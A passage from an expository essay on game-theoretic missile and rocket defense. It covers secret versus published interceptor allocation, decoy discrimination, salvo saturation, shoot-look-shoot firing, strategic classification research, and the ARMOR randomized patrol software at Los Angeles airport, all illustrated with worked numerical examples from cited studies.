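| 2 | 6 in 9 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 9 in 9 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 9 in 9 | 1/4 |

On average, each warhead destroys at most a third of a target however the attacker divides them, so 18 warheads destroy at most six targets. The attacker can reach that maximum by sending two warheads to every target or three to each of six targets.

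The defender cannot guarantee average losses below six targets, because the attacker can randomize too. Suppose the attacker sends one warhead to three targets, two to another three and three to the rest, all chosen at random. A target with one interceptor then survives a third of the time, and a target with two survives two-thirds of the time. Each interceptor saves at most a third of a target on average, so nine interceptors save at most three targets and the other six are lost. *Preferential Strategies* (Matheson, 1966), written for the Air Force, and *"Shell Game" Aspects of Mobile Terminal ABM Systems* (Strauch, 1967), a RAND memorandum, contain general formulas that give the same figure. Assigning one interceptor to each target loses nine targets, while the best policy loses six, so the exploitability of the one-per-target policy is three.

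If the draw leaks, the gain disappears. The attacker sends one warhead to each undefended target, two to each target with one interceptor and three to each target with two, destroying all nine targets with 3 + 6 + 9 = 18 warheads. Against a smaller attack, a leak leaves the defender worse off than an openly even division would, as it did with the two sites. Nine warheads would destroy three targets on average if the draw stayed secret, four if every target openly had one interceptor, and six if the attacker knew the uneven division.

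Matheson works through a case with four targets, five interceptors and five warheads. If the attacker can see how the interceptors are divided among the targets, it destroys two targets whatever the defender does. The defender can limit the average loss to 1.5 targets by always assigning none, one, two and two interceptors and secretly shuffling which target gets which number. Varying the numbers as well lowers the loss only to 35/24, or about 1.46. A defender could therefore tell auditors, or even the enemy, how many targets receive each level of protection with little added loss, as long as the shuffle stays secret.

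### A defense that needs no secrecy

Shuffling does not help a defender whose launchers are visible and cannot move. The Prim-Read defense is meant for this situation. It is designed so that an attacker who knows the whole allocation gains no advantage, because no target is more rewarding to attack than the others.

Suppose three targets are worth 6, 4 and 2, and the defender has nine perfect interceptors.

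| Value of target | Interceptors, Prim-Read | Value lost per warhead | Interceptors, equal shares | Value lost per warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 6/6 = 1 | 3 | 6/4 = 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 4/4 = 1 | 3 | 4/4 = 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/2 = 1 | 3 | 2/4 = 0.5 |

Under the Prim-Read allocation, the attacker needs one warhead for each unit of value it destroys, whichever target it strikes. With equal shares, it would strike the most valuable target first and destroy 1.5 units per warhead, so four warheads would destroy 6 units instead of 4. An attack by only two or three warheads would destroy the least valuable target under Prim-Read but nothing under equal shares, so a defender who is sure the attack will be that small might reasonably prefer equal shares.

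*Nationwide Defense Against Nuclear Weapons* (Karr, 1981) adds a condition for choosing which targets to defend. Defended targets should be at least as attractive to the attacker as undefended ones, because otherwise it will attack the undefended ones and avoid the interceptors. In the example, the defender can safely leave a village worth 1 unprotected, since a warhead aimed there gains one unit, as it would anywhere else. Leaving a port worth 3 undefended would be a mistake, because the first warhead would gain three units there and none of the nine interceptors would stop it.

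Real interceptors miss, and then no number of them can guarantee a price. In Karr's model the warheads reach a target one after another, and the defender decides in advance how many interceptors to fire at each. The Prim-Read rule gives every warhead, up to a chosen number p, the same probability of being the one that destroys the target. A late warhead may find the target already gone, so the defender can afford to oppose it less. The i-th warhead may get through with probability

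1 / (p − i + 1)

For the target worth 4, with p = 4, these probabilities are 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1. If each interceptor works half the time, the defender needs two for the first warhead, two for the second (after rounding up), one for the third and none for the fourth. That makes five interceptors, compared with three if they were perfect. The attacker still cannot expect to destroy more than one unit of value per warhead, but this limit now holds only on average. A single warhead now destroys the target one time in four, which could never happen with perfect interceptors.

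Publishing the allocation also helps the attacker when interceptors are perfect. For the nine equal targets, Prim-Read assigns one interceptor to each, so the attacker needs two warheads per target. The secret shuffle raises this to three. The shuffle is therefore better if the defender can keep it secret. Otherwise the defender should use Prim-Read, because an attacker who learned the shuffled allocation could destroy three of the targets with one warhead each.

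### When the attacker knows what the defender expects

The defender has to know roughly how many warheads are coming to choose a preferential defense. Bracken, Falk and Tai of the Institute for Defense Analyses examined what happens if the defender guesses wrong and the attacker knows the guess, in *Robustness of Preallocated Preferential Defense with Assumed Attack Size* (1986).

In one case the defender has 1,000 targets and 3,000 perfect interceptors and expects at most 3,000 warheads. The best defense on that assumption gives no interceptors to a seventh of the targets, one to another seventh, and so on up to six, and keeps the assignment secret. An attacker who knows the assumption can work out this distribution. Because no target has more than six interceptors, an attacker with 7,000 warheads can destroy all 1,000 targets by sending seven to each, without knowing where any interceptor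 is.

A defender who had expected 7,000 warheads would have saved 231 targets on average. The mistaken defender would have saved just as many if the attacker did not know about the mistake. Such an attacker would spread its warheads at random in the way that works best against a well-informed defender, and the two defenses do equally well against that attack. Underestimating the attack therefore does no harm until the attacker finds out. The attacker can then destroy 231 more targets on average, even though no interceptor positions have leaked.

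Overestimating the attack is also dangerous. A defender that plans for 6,000 warheads leaves half the targets undefended so that it can defend others with up to 11 interceptors each. An attacker with only 1,000 warheads then sends one to each target and destroys 500. A correct estimate would have limited the loss to 143.

Bracken, Brooks and Falk (1987), in *Robust preallocated preferential defense*, avoid relying on a single assumed attack size. Their *robust defense* is a division of interceptors that does fairly well over a range of attack sizes, though it may not be the best for any of them. The attacker knows that the defender is using this division, but not which targets the interceptors are assigned to. The attacker then chooses how many warheads to send and makes the best attack for that number.

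The 1986 study compared how many targets survived under a robust defense with how many would have survived if the defender had known the attack size. With 3,000 interceptors, a robust defense could guarantee 65 percent of that second number for any attack of 1,000 to 12,000 warheads. Extending the range to 18,000 lowered the guarantee to 57 percent. The table gives the average number of surviving targets out of 1,000 when the attacker knows everything except the secret assignment.

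| Warheads | Defender knew the number | Defender assumed 3,000 or fewer | Robust up to 12,000 | Robust up to 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 857 | 857 | 558 | 490 |
| 3,000 | 571 | 571 | 372 | 327 |
| 7,000 | 231 | 0 | 162 | 132 |
| 12,000 | 130 | 0 | 85 | 84 |
| 18,000 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 49 |

With this hedge, the defender loses about 200 more targets to the attack it expected but saves 162 more from one over twice as large. Measured against a defender who knew the number of warheads, its exploitability at 7,000 warheads falls from 231 targets to 69. The sacrifice shrinks as the defender adds interceptors. With 6,000 interceptors, the guarantees over the two ranges are 83 and 70 percent, and with 9,000 they are 96 and 82 percent.

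The robust defense still depends on an assumption about the size of the attack, because someone has to choose the range. With 3,000 interceptors, the version built for up to 12,000 warheads saves nothing at 18,000, and the wider version saves nothing at 27,000. An enemy who learns the upper limit and can exceed it by enough has the same opportunity as before. Still, a wide range is harder to exceed than a single estimate, and intelligence services are more likely to be right about it.

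### Interceptors that keep moving

Strauch's memorandum is about how a defender might keep the assignment secret in practice. He imagined interceptors that could move, for example by aircraft, faster than the attacker could find them and retarget its warheads. He compared them with the same number of interceptors at fixed sites the attacker knew.

His worked case has 1,000 targets and 3,000 warheads. With 2,000 interceptors at known sites, two per target, the attacker spends three warheads on each target and destroys everything. If the attacker doesn't know where the interceptors are, the same 2,000 save 400 targets. With 3,000 interceptors, 250 targets survive if the sites are known and 571 if they are hidden. When the sites are hidden, the attacker wastes warheads by sending too many to undefended targets and too few to heavily defended ones.

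Strauch also calculated how many interceptors a defender must add, as the attacker adds warheads, so that the same number of targets survive. The middle column below comes from his table, and the right-hand column applies his formula for known sites.

| Targets to save, out of 1,000 | Interceptors per extra 1,000 warheads, hidden | Interceptors per extra 1,000 warheads, known |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 1,010 |
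| 100 | 200 | 1,111 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 900 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

If the defender wants to save at least half its targets, hiding the interceptors is worth as much as doubling their number. If it needs only ten of 1,000 targets to survive, hiding is worth far more, because the attacker has to overwhelm every target to be sure of destroying the last ten. This made the idea attractive for protecting nuclear missiles, where a small surviving force might be enough to deter an attack. It is less useful for protecting cities, because the other 990 could still be destroyed.

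With missiles, the defender can also add empty launch sites that look like occupied ones. Suppose it has 100 missiles and wants 50 to survive. If there are t sites and the attacker has m warheads, Strauch's formula says the defender needs about 50 × (2m/t − 1) interceptors, so adding sites reduces the number of interceptors it needs. If a site costs as much as an interceptor, the total cost is lowest when the number of sites is the square root of 2 × 50 × m. Against 10,000 warheads, that means 1,000 sites and 950 interceptors. Against 40,000, it means 2,000 sites and 1,950 interceptors. The defender can therefore offset a fourfold increase in warheads by roughly doubling its spending on sites and interceptors.

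These comparisons count interceptors and launch sites but leave out the radars and the aircraft or trucks needed to keep everything moving. They also assume that the hiding works. If the enemy can track a mobile force, that force is no better hidden than a shuffled arrangement that has leaked.

### Deciding after the attack is visible

A defender may not need to hide its interceptor assignments if it doesn't have to make them in advance. Suppose each of the nine interceptors in the first example can reach any of the nine targets, and the defender sees where all 18 warheads are going before it fires. It could announce that it will save the most lightly attacked targets first. The attacker's best response is to send two warheads to each target, after which the defender saves four targets with eight interceptors and loses five. The attacker would need at least 25 warheads to prevent the defender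 from saving four.

The defender loses one fewer target than with the secret shuffle, even though it follows a fixed rule that the attacker can read. Knowing the rule gains the attacker little, because the attacker has to commit first and the defender's allocation then depends on the attack.

Few defenders have interceptors with that much reach, and an attacker can also keep the defender from seeing the attack in advance. Karr points out that an attacker has good reason to send its warheads to each target one after another, to avoid revealing its plan before it must. The defender then has to fire at the first warhead without knowing how many will follow.

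Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2005), in *A Two-Sided Optimization for Theater Ballistic Missile Defense*, quantified the difference between hiding positions and hiding decisions. Their planning model, JOINT DEFENDER, positions ships and land batteries to minimize the worst damage that an attacker who can see the defenses could do. None of the three planning systems they reviewed, all then in American service, allowed for an enemy who reacts to the defenses it sees. They tested the model on two hypothetical North Korean attacks, with at most one missile per target in the first and up to ten in the second. They measured damage in points, with each of the 12 targets worth about 7 to 10 points per hit.

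| What the attacker can see | Expected damage, first scenario | Expected damage, heavier scenario |
|---|---|---|
| There is no defense | 103.0 | 829.9 |
| Positions and planned interceptions | 22.7 | 456.1 |
| Positions only | 1.0 | 394.4 |
| Positions on land, but not ships | not reported | 355.5 |
| Nothing | 1.0 | 152.2 |

In the first scenario, nearly all the damage disappeared once the defender could reassign its interceptors after the attacker had settled on a plan, and hiding their positions added nothing. In the heavier scenario, the interceptors ran short and their positions mattered much more. Brown and colleagues value complete secrecy there at 303.9 points relative to full visibility and 242.2 points relative to visible positions. The smaller figure is the better estimate of the value of hiding the positions, since the larger one includes the benefit of late reassignment.

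Even 242.2 is probably too high for a war in which the enemy learns. In the model, the attacker plans against the defenses it can see and never suspects that there are others, while the defender knows which attack is coming. Brown and colleagues describe complete surprise as a best case. An attacker in Matheson's or Strauch's model is much harder to fool because it knows how many interceptors exist and allows for them. In Brown's model, when the attacker could also secretly move its missiles to other launch sites, expected damage with hidden ships rose from 355.5 to 394.7, which eliminated the benefit of hiding the ships.

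### Letting an inspector count

Secrecy makes it hard for arms-control inspectors to check that a country has no more missiles and interceptors than it has agreed to. Bracken and Brooks (1983), in *Attack and Defense of ICBMs Deceptively Based*, looked for a way to let inspectors check this without helping an attacker. They imagined 200 missiles hidden among 1,000 shelters, spread over ten identical areas. An inspector could choose one area, count what was in it and multiply by ten.

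That works only if every area also has the same number of interceptors, and an attacker would then know the number too. Bracken and Brooks therefore compared equal shares with two unequal divisions, in which half the areas held 70 or 90 percent of the interceptors. The attacker could divide its warheads among the areas in the same three ways.

The answer depended on what the defender did inside each area. If it assigned each interceptor to a particular missile beforehand, equal shares saved fewer missiles than a lopsided division whenever the attacker was clearly stronger, because a lopsided division protected at least some areas properly. If it waited to see which shelters were under attack and then defended the most lightly attacked missiles first, all three divisions did about equally well when the attacker was stronger. Waiting also saved more missiles. In one case with 4,000 warheads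 and 200 interceptors, 45 survived instead of 8.

So the defender loses almost nothing by opening its totals to inspection, provided it can still hide which shelters hold missiles and decide late which ones to defend. The case for this is good but incomplete. Bracken and Brooks assumed that the attacker cannot destroy the interceptors first, ran 30 simulated attacks for each combination of forces, and did not model the inspection itself. An inspector who opens the shelters in an area learns where its missiles are, so the defender would have to shuffle them again afterward. If a government hid extra interceptors in one area out of ten, an inspector who chose a single area at random would miss them nine times in ten.

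## Models of filters, decoys and wave timing

Cold War allocation models mostly assumed that every incoming warhead was real and dangerous, and that the defender had time to fire at it. A battery protecting a town from rockets or drones can't rely on these assumptions, so it needs rules for ignoring rockets that will land in fields, telling warheads from decoys, and fitting its shots into a few minutes or seconds. Small models can separate what an enemy gains by knowing these rules from the damage it could do without knowing them.

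### Ignoring rockets that will miss

An attacker fires 100 unguided rockets at a town, and the impact-point filter predicts that 25 will land on protected ground. The battery fires one interceptor at each of those 25 and ignores the rest. If interceptors work 80 percent of the time, five rockets hit the town. Without a filter, the battery would need 100 interceptors to get the same result.

If the attacker improves its aim so that 50 rockets head for protected ground, the battery uses 50 interceptors and ten rockets get through. A stock of 100 now lasts for two such attacks instead of four. This gain comes from better aim and has little to do with the filter. Any policy that tries to stop 50 dangerous rockets needs at least 50 interceptors, and the attacker would want to aim better whether or not it knew how the battery chose its targets. The filter also keeps the attacker from exhausting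 the battery with the cheapest rockets. Those would be enough against a battery that fires at everything, because rockets that land in fields would use up interceptors as well as accurate ones do.

Knowing about the filter helps an attacker only if a rocket can still do harm after the software has classified it as harmless, which can happen in four ways.

The prediction may be wrong near a boundary. Suppose the software's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 meters, and a rocket will land 50 meters inside the edge of town. The software will place it outside the edge 31 percent of the time. With a safety margin of 200 meters, it would ignore the rocket less than 1 percent of the time, but the battery would use more interceptors. Around a circular town with a radius of 2 kilometers, the margin enlarges the defended area by 21 percent, so if rockets fall evenly over the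 district, the battery fires 21 percent more often. This weakness matters mainly against accurate weapons, because a rocket that scatters over a kilometer can't reliably hit a strip 50 meters wide.

The object may change course after the prediction. A battery can keep recalculating until the last moment when an interceptor could still reach the object, but it cannot respond to later turns. An object that drifts sideways at 50 meters per second moves its landing point by 250 meters in five seconds and by a kilometer in twenty. A battery that can decide later therefore needs a smaller margin.

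The damage may spread beyond the predicted impact point. A large warhead, or a cluster warhead that scatters small bombs, can land outside the margin and still hurt people inside it. The right margin depends on the weapon, so the software has to identify the weapon before ignoring it.

Finally, the map may be out of date. Suppose it leaves out an orchard where the army now keeps a fuel store. An enemy who learns this can fire 20 accurate rockets at the store and all 20 will hit, even though the battery has a full stock of interceptors. If the orchard were on the map, about four would hit. The rule therefore accounts for 16 of the hits, and the interceptors' failure rate for the other four. Correcting the map requires no new hardware, but if the battery suddenly starts defending an orchard, the enemy can infer that something is there.

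### Adapting to a published rule

In all four cases, the software uses the predicted impact point as a substitute for harm, and the attacker finds a way to do harm that the predicted impact point doesn't reflect. Computer scientists study similar problems in lending, university admissions and spam filtering under the name *strategic classification*. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that notices children from homes with many books do well. If the school admits children on that basis, parents can buy books that nobody reads.

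In their model, a player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. A second player, Contestant, knows the rule and can change the data Jury sees, at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant will change the data only if this costs less than 2. Jury can foresee these changes and choose the rule that makes the fewest mistakes after them.

Under one broad class of assumptions about how hard profiles are to fake, the best rule is to accept only those that are hard enough to fake, and a computer can quickly learn the cutoff from examples. Without such assumptions, even getting close to the best rule can be computationally infeasible. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and their estimate of how hard gaming was for spammers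 was far off.

Braverman and Garg (2020) give a simpler example in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*. Applicants have scores from 1 to 100, and those with at least 50 are qualified. Raising a score by one point costs a third of what acceptance is worth. If the published cutoff is 50, unqualified applicants with 48 or 49 will raise their scores and get in. If it is 52, an applicant with 49 gains nothing by doing so, because the three extra points would cost as much as acceptance is worth. Qualified applicants with 50 or 51 still gain by raising their scores. The cutoff of 52 therefore makes no mistakes, even though everyone knows it and some applicants game it.

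A safety margin around a town works like the two extra points. If it isn't worthwhile for an attacker to shift a rocket's apparent landing point by more than 200 meters, a published margin of 200 meters removes the benefit of shifting it. But the burden of the margin falls on the defender, whereas qualified applicants make the extra effort themselves because they want the college to classify them correctly. An attacker whose rocket will land harmlessly just outside town is happy for the battery to waste an interceptor on it.

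Hardt and colleagues argue that keeping a rule secret is not a robust solution, because information leaks and outsiders can learn the rule from its results. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the error rate when people respond to their own estimate of a hidden rule, minus the error rate when they respond to the published rule. This difference can be large even if the estimate is good, because people who change their data end up crowded around the cutoff, where small errors in the estimate matter most. It can also be negative, which means that hiding the rule reduces errors.

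Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, found a similar problem when people respond to a weighted average of past rules, as students might rely on earlier years' admission cutoffs. In some cases, hiding the current rule multiplies the worst-case number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), where γ is between 0 and 1 and is higher the longer people remember old rules. At γ = 0.9, the worst case has about ten times as many mistakes. The comparison covers only deterministic rules.

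None of this is a good reason for a defender to publish its map. Hiding a rule hurts a bank partly because some good borrowers misjudge what the bank wants and fail to qualify. In a zero-sum contest, an enemy who misjudges a given policy can't do more damage than one who makes a best response to it, so the price of opacity is never above zero. But Ghalme and colleagues also point out that a firm that hides its rule from customers doesn't know how they will respond, and a defender with a secret map likewise knows less about what the enemy will try.

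Partial disclosure is another option. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) let the decision-maker publish a set of possible rules and privately choose one. For example, a firm might announce that its interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, without saying which. They conclude that a moderate amount of ambiguity works best. But they assume that people are cautious and make an effort only if it will satisfy every rule in the set. An attacker with hundreds of rockets doesn't need each one to succeed and can choose tactics by their average result, so ambiguity is likely to deter it less.

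Randomized rules don't depend on that caution. In Braverman and Garg's example, the college could accept a third of applicants with 49, two-thirds of those with 50 and everyone with 51 or more. An extra point then raises the chance of acceptance by at most a third and takes effort equal to a third of the value of acceptance, so nobody gains by faking. With one applicant at each score, the college makes two-thirds of a mistake on average. The cutoff of 52 produced no mistakes, but the two qualified applicants who had to raise their scores used a combined effort equal to the value of one acceptance. If that effort counts as a loss, the randomized rule is slightly better.

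Braverman and Garg note that the college has to be able to commit to such a rule. Once everyone reports a true score, the college could do better by secretly using a cutoff of 50, and applicants who expect this will start faking again. A battery could likewise engage rockets near the edge of town with a probability that falls gradually with distance, which would leave the enemy no sharp boundary to exploit. As in the two-site example, the random draws would have to stay secret. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) treats rules whose draws are revealed as a separate case.

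### Warheads among decoys

The filter screens out real weapons that will miss, but it does not remove decoys, which are fake weapons that appear to be on target. In a simple example, 10 armed weapons and 30 decoys approach a battery with 20 interceptors. If the battery cannot tell them apart and fires at 20 of them, it will fire at five armed weapons on average and destroy four, so six will get through.

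If the battery has software that flags 90 percent of armed objects and 20 percent of decoys, it flags nine armed objects and six decoys on average. Firing one interceptor at each destroys an average of 7.2 armed objects and leaves five interceptors.

| What the battery can do | Interceptors fired | Leakers | Interceptors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell objects apart | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| Fires once at each flagged object | 15 | 2.8 | 5 |
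| Also fires the spare five at flagged objects | 20 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Recognizes every armed object and fires twice | 20 | 0.4 | 0 |

The last row shows that a shortage of interceptors causes little of the damage when the battery can identify the right targets. With no discrimination, the other 5.6 leakers get through because the sensors can't tell objects apart. The attacker can benefit from this without knowing the engagement policy, because any policy for choosing among identical-looking objects would do equally badly on average.

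Discrimination also makes it harder to exhaust the battery. If the battery fires at everything, the attacker needs ten decoys to use up the interceptors left after one shot at each armed object. With the software, the attacker needs 55, because the battery will fire at only 11 of them.

An attacker who learns what the software measures can disguise its warheads as decoys instead of adding more decoys. If the software now flags only 60 percent of armed objects, it flags six of them and six decoys. The battery fires 12 interceptors, leaving eight unused, and an average of 5.2 armed objects get through. Firing those eight at unflagged objects would reduce the average to about 4.3, so the rule of never firing at unflagged objects accounts for roughly 0.9 leakers. Most of the remaining increase comes from the disguise, and the defender would need to measure something else to undo it.

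Cunningham studied a much harder version at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in *Optimal Allocation and Effectiveness of Midcourse Interceptors in a Layered Defense* (1989). The United States was considering a defense that would try to hit Soviet nuclear warheads as they coasted through space. In Cunningham's main example, each warhead travels in a cluster of 100 objects. A sensor gives each object a score, and the scores of warheads and decoys follow two bell curves of equal width. The *K-factor* is the distance between the centers of the curves, measured in standard deviations.

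The battery ranks the objects by how likely each is to be the warhead. It aims each interceptor where it adds most to the chance of destroying the warhead, which may mean firing again at an object it has already shot at. It can also tell which target each warhead is heading for and protect the targets that are easiest to defend, a form of preferential defense.

The last column below shows Cunningham's estimates of how many interceptors are needed to save half the targets. These estimates assume that the attacker launches eight warheads at each target and that the defender can check its results twice. The middle columns are calculated from the bell curves, with a cutoff halfway between their centers.

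| K-factor | Share of warheads missed and of decoys flagged | Decoys flagged per warhead | Interceptors needed per warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 16 | about 13 |
| 3 | 7% | 7 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 2% | 2 | less than 1 |

A sensor with a K-factor of 3 is quite good, but decoys are so numerous that it still flags about seven decoys for every warhead. Reducing the K-factor to 2 multiplies the number of interceptors needed by five. Losing both chances to check results multiplies it by about 2.5, and trying to save 90 percent of the targets instead of half roughly doubles it. Cunningham concluded that the quality of discrimination was "by far the strongest determinant of performance".

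The defender could avoid some of this problem by destroying missiles before they release their decoys. One space-based interceptor used early could replace about eight used later at a K-factor of 2, about four at 3, and one and a half at 4.

The finding is persuasive for attacks with around 100 decoys per warhead, but with only a few decoys, better discrimination would help much less. Cunningham also assumed that the attacker knew the number of interceptors and divided its warheads accordingly, but not that it redesigned its decoys to fool the sensor. The K-factor was a fixed input, whereas in a real contest both sides affect it. An enemy who knows which measurement separates warheads from decoys can concentrate on faking it, so predictable discrimination could harm the defense more than it does in the model. Cunningham admits that analysts commonly use bell curves for lack of anything better.

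### Thirty arrivals at once

Even a battery with perfect discrimination can be saturated. Suppose it has 40 interceptors, can engage ten objects per window and destroys 80 percent of the objects it engages. If 30 armed drones arrive in the same window, it engages ten and destroys eight. The other 22 get through, while 30 interceptors go unused. If the drones arrive in three groups of ten, each in its own window, the battery engages all 30 and only six get through.

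The 16 additional leakers result from the battery's limited capacity. Changing the engagement policy would not prevent them, because 20 drones go unopposed whichever ten the battery engages. Hiding the battery's limit hardly helps either. In this model, sending drones together never reduces the number of leakers, so an attacker can do it without knowing the limit. Secrecy is useful mainly when a large simultaneous launch is difficult or dangerous, because the attacker then has to guess how large a launch is worth attempting.

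Armstrong (2014), in *Modeling short-range ballistic missile defense and Israel's Iron Dome system*, examined this trade-off using public data from the November 2012 fighting. In his model, the defense's performance could be highly sensitive to salvo size. Militants in Gaza could have done far more damage by grouping their rockets into large salvos, but Israeli efforts to suppress their launches may have made this difficult.

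Armstrong also found that systems with higher interception rates are more "fragile" when overloaded. To see how this can happen, suppose a battery can engage ten rockets and stops 90 percent of those. One rocket gets through when ten arrive, and 11 get through when 20 arrive. If the battery stops only half, the number rises from five to 15. The better battery still lets fewer rockets through, but the number grows elevenfold instead of threefold, so its record against small attacks is a poor guide to how it will perform against large ones.

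A battery's rule for the order in which it engages targets can also be a weakness. Suppose 20 identical-looking objects, ten of them armed, arrive in one window at a battery that can engage ten. If the battery always engages the first ten, an attacker who knows this can send the decoys first, and all ten armed objects get through. If the battery sees all 20 before firing and chooses ten at random, it destroys four armed objects on average, whatever order they arrive in. The attacker can prevent any policy from doing better by shuffling the order. The best policy therefore lets six armed objects through on average, compared with ten under "first come, first served", so the exploitability of that rule is four.

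*The bang–soak theory of missile attack and terminal defense* (2005) describes how decoys weaken a defense when the attacker knows how its interceptors are allocated. The attacker can "soak up" a target's interceptors with its least effective warheads, which may be decoys. A target with two perfect interceptors is therefore safe from two warheads but not from two decoys and one warhead.

### Shoot, look, shoot

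When objects arrive far enough apart, the battery can save interceptors by firing again only after a miss, which analysts call *shoot-look-shoot*. If each interceptor succeeds with probability p and the battery is willing to fire up to N at one object, the object gets through with probability (1 − p)^N, however the battery divides them into salvos. The division affects how many interceptors it uses. For salvos of s₁, s₂ and s₃ interceptors, the average is

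s₁ + s₂(1 − p)^s₁ + s₃(1 − p)^(s₁ + s₂)

because the battery fires a later salvo only if all the earlier interceptors missed. With p at 0.7 and three interceptors, the results are as follows.

| Salvos | Chance that the object gets through | Average interceptors used |
|---|---|---|
| Three together | 2.7% | 3.00 |
| Two, then one | 2.7% | 2.09 |
| One, then two | 2.7% | 1.60 |
| One, then one, then one | 2.7% | 1.39 |

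Atkinson and Kress (2025), in *Hard and Soft Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats*, proved that this pattern holds generally when the battery has enough interceptors for the whole attack. The battery should use every opportunity to fire, as long as it has an interceptor for each, and no salvo should be smaller than the one before. The first look saves far more than the second, so they suggest that a defender should invest in one look but may not find more worth the cost. In a similar result from Cunningham's example, giving a target a 70 percent chance of survival took 28 interceptors without a look, 13 with one look and 11 with two.

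These savings depend on the crew seeing correctly whether a target still poses a threat. Atkinson and Kress assume that the crew always knows whether an interceptor has worked, but does not always know whether jamming has. A jammed drone may keep flying for a while, and the crew may waste interceptors on it. If a quarter of destroyed objects still appeared to be a threat, the average number of interceptors fired per object under "one, then two" would rise from 1.60 to 1.95.

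The best salvo size also depends on the stock of weapons. Kalyanam and Clarkson (2021), in *Sequential attack salvo size is monotonic nondecreasing in both time and inventory*, studied repeated shots at a single target when each weapon has a cost. They proved that the best salvo never shrinks as time passes if the stock stays the same, or as the stock grows. Losing one weapon from the stock reduces the best salvo by at most one. Time has this effect because a saved weapon becomes less useful as the chances to fire it run out.

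A saved interceptor could stop a later threat. Suppose a battery has two interceptors, each with an 80 percent chance of stopping a threat, and one opportunity to fire at each threat. Firing both at the first threat instead of one reduces that threat's chance of getting through from 20 to 4 percent, which prevents 0.16 leakers on average. Saving the second interceptor prevents 0.8 leakers on average if another threat comes. The battery should therefore fire both only if the estimated chance of another threat is below 20 percent.

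Glazebrook and Washburn (2004) explain in their review, *Shoot-Look-Shoot*, that analysts model longer attacks by solving the last decision first and working backward. Atkinson and Kress show that if the attack is certain to use up the battery's stock, the battery should fire only one interceptor at a time, so that two never destroy the same object. With 100 interceptors that work 70 percent of the time, single shots destroy 70 objects on average, while pairs destroy only 45.5.

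An enemy can exploit a defender's expectations about what is coming. If the battery saves its second interceptor for a threat that never arrives, it can expect 0.16 more leakers than necessary. If it fires both and a second threat follows, it can expect 1.04 leakers instead of 0.4, an excess of 0.64, which is four times as large. An unsure defender should therefore lean toward saving interceptors, and an enemy gains most by making an attack look finished.

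The attacker can also affect how many chances the battery gets to fire. Atkinson and Kress consider an attacker who can launch from close range, which leaves the battery only one chance, or from farther away, which allows up to three. Launching from close range exposes the launchers, so the attacker may launch fewer weapons. When the attacker launched an average of 12 weapons from close range and 18 from long range, close range was a fairly reliable choice. When the close-range average was only six and interceptors worked 70 percent of the time, long range was clearly better.

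Most of this advantage comes from the shortage of time, but a rigid firing rule would add to it. A battery that always fires one interceptor first and saves two for later would get only one shot at a weapon launched from close range. With p at 0.7, 30 percent of these weapons would get through, compared with 2.7 percent if the battery fired all three. The defender can fix this with a rule that checks the time available and fires all three together when there won't be a second chance. An enemy that launches from close range can still make the battery use three interceptors per weapon instead of an average of 1.6, whether or not it knows the rule.

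## Experiments with human attackers and with trained ones

The models described so far assume an attacker that learns the policy and then plays a best response. Human attackers may be worse at this, because they get tired, misjudge odds and see only part of what the defender does. A program that can practice against a copy of the defense may come much closer to a best response. Researchers have tested both kinds of attacker, mostly with airport patrols, treasure games and the board game Go.

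### Random checkpoints at an airport

Until 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport alternated their vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport, so a checkpoint that was active one day would be inactive the next (Pita, Jain and colleagues, *Deployed ARMOR Protection*). The police varied the cycle a little, but Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010) found in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* that no checkpoint in the old schedules stayed in place for two days running. Anyone who passed a checkpoint therefore knew one road that would be clear the next day.

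ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes), software from the University of Southern California, replaced this routine. It has been scheduling checkpoints since August 2007 and bomb-sniffing dog patrols since November of that year. It applies the theory of commitment, assuming that an attacker can learn the probabilities by watching but not the schedule drawn for a given day.

The police enter the number of checkpoints or dog teams, the hours and the days. The software already has a list of roads or terminals and estimates of traffic and passengers at different times. Security experts supplied formulas that turn this information into payoffs for each target, stating what the police and the attacker each gain or lose if a patrol is there and if it isn't. In an example from Jain and colleagues, the police get 5 if they cover the target and −20 if they don't, while the attacker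 gets −10 and 30. If the police cover it with probability c, the attacker can expect

30(1 − c) − 10c = 30 − 40c

The attacker's expected payoff falls to zero at c = 0.75, so an attacker who gains nothing by not attacking will leave the target alone if the police cover it more than 75% of the time.

The payoffs depend on the kind of attacker, since a well-financed group could do more damage than an amateur. Someone also has to estimate how likely each kind is. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, gives the example of a 20 percent chance of the well-financed group and an 80 percent chance of the amateur. The contest is not zero-sum, because even a captured attacker may benefit from the publicity.

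An algorithm called DOBSS then finds the patrol probabilities that give the police the highest average payoff, given that each kind of attacker will respond with its own best choice. An older method combined all the attackers into one, with a separate plan for every combination of their choices, so four kinds of attacker with eight options each would have 8⁴, or 4,096, combined plans. DOBSS avoids this by keeping the attackers separate. In tests on a week of dog patrols, with 784 possible police actions, it solved the problem for four kinds of attacker in under 80 seconds, while the older method could not finish within 20 minutes for three.

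The software draws a schedule from the resulting list of probabilities and displays it as a spreadsheet. Suppose there are three roads and two checkpoints, and road C matters much less than A and B. The software might choose A and B with probability 70 percent, A and C with 15 percent, and B and C with 15 percent. Roads A and B then each have a checkpoint 85 percent of the time, and road C has one 30 percent of the time.

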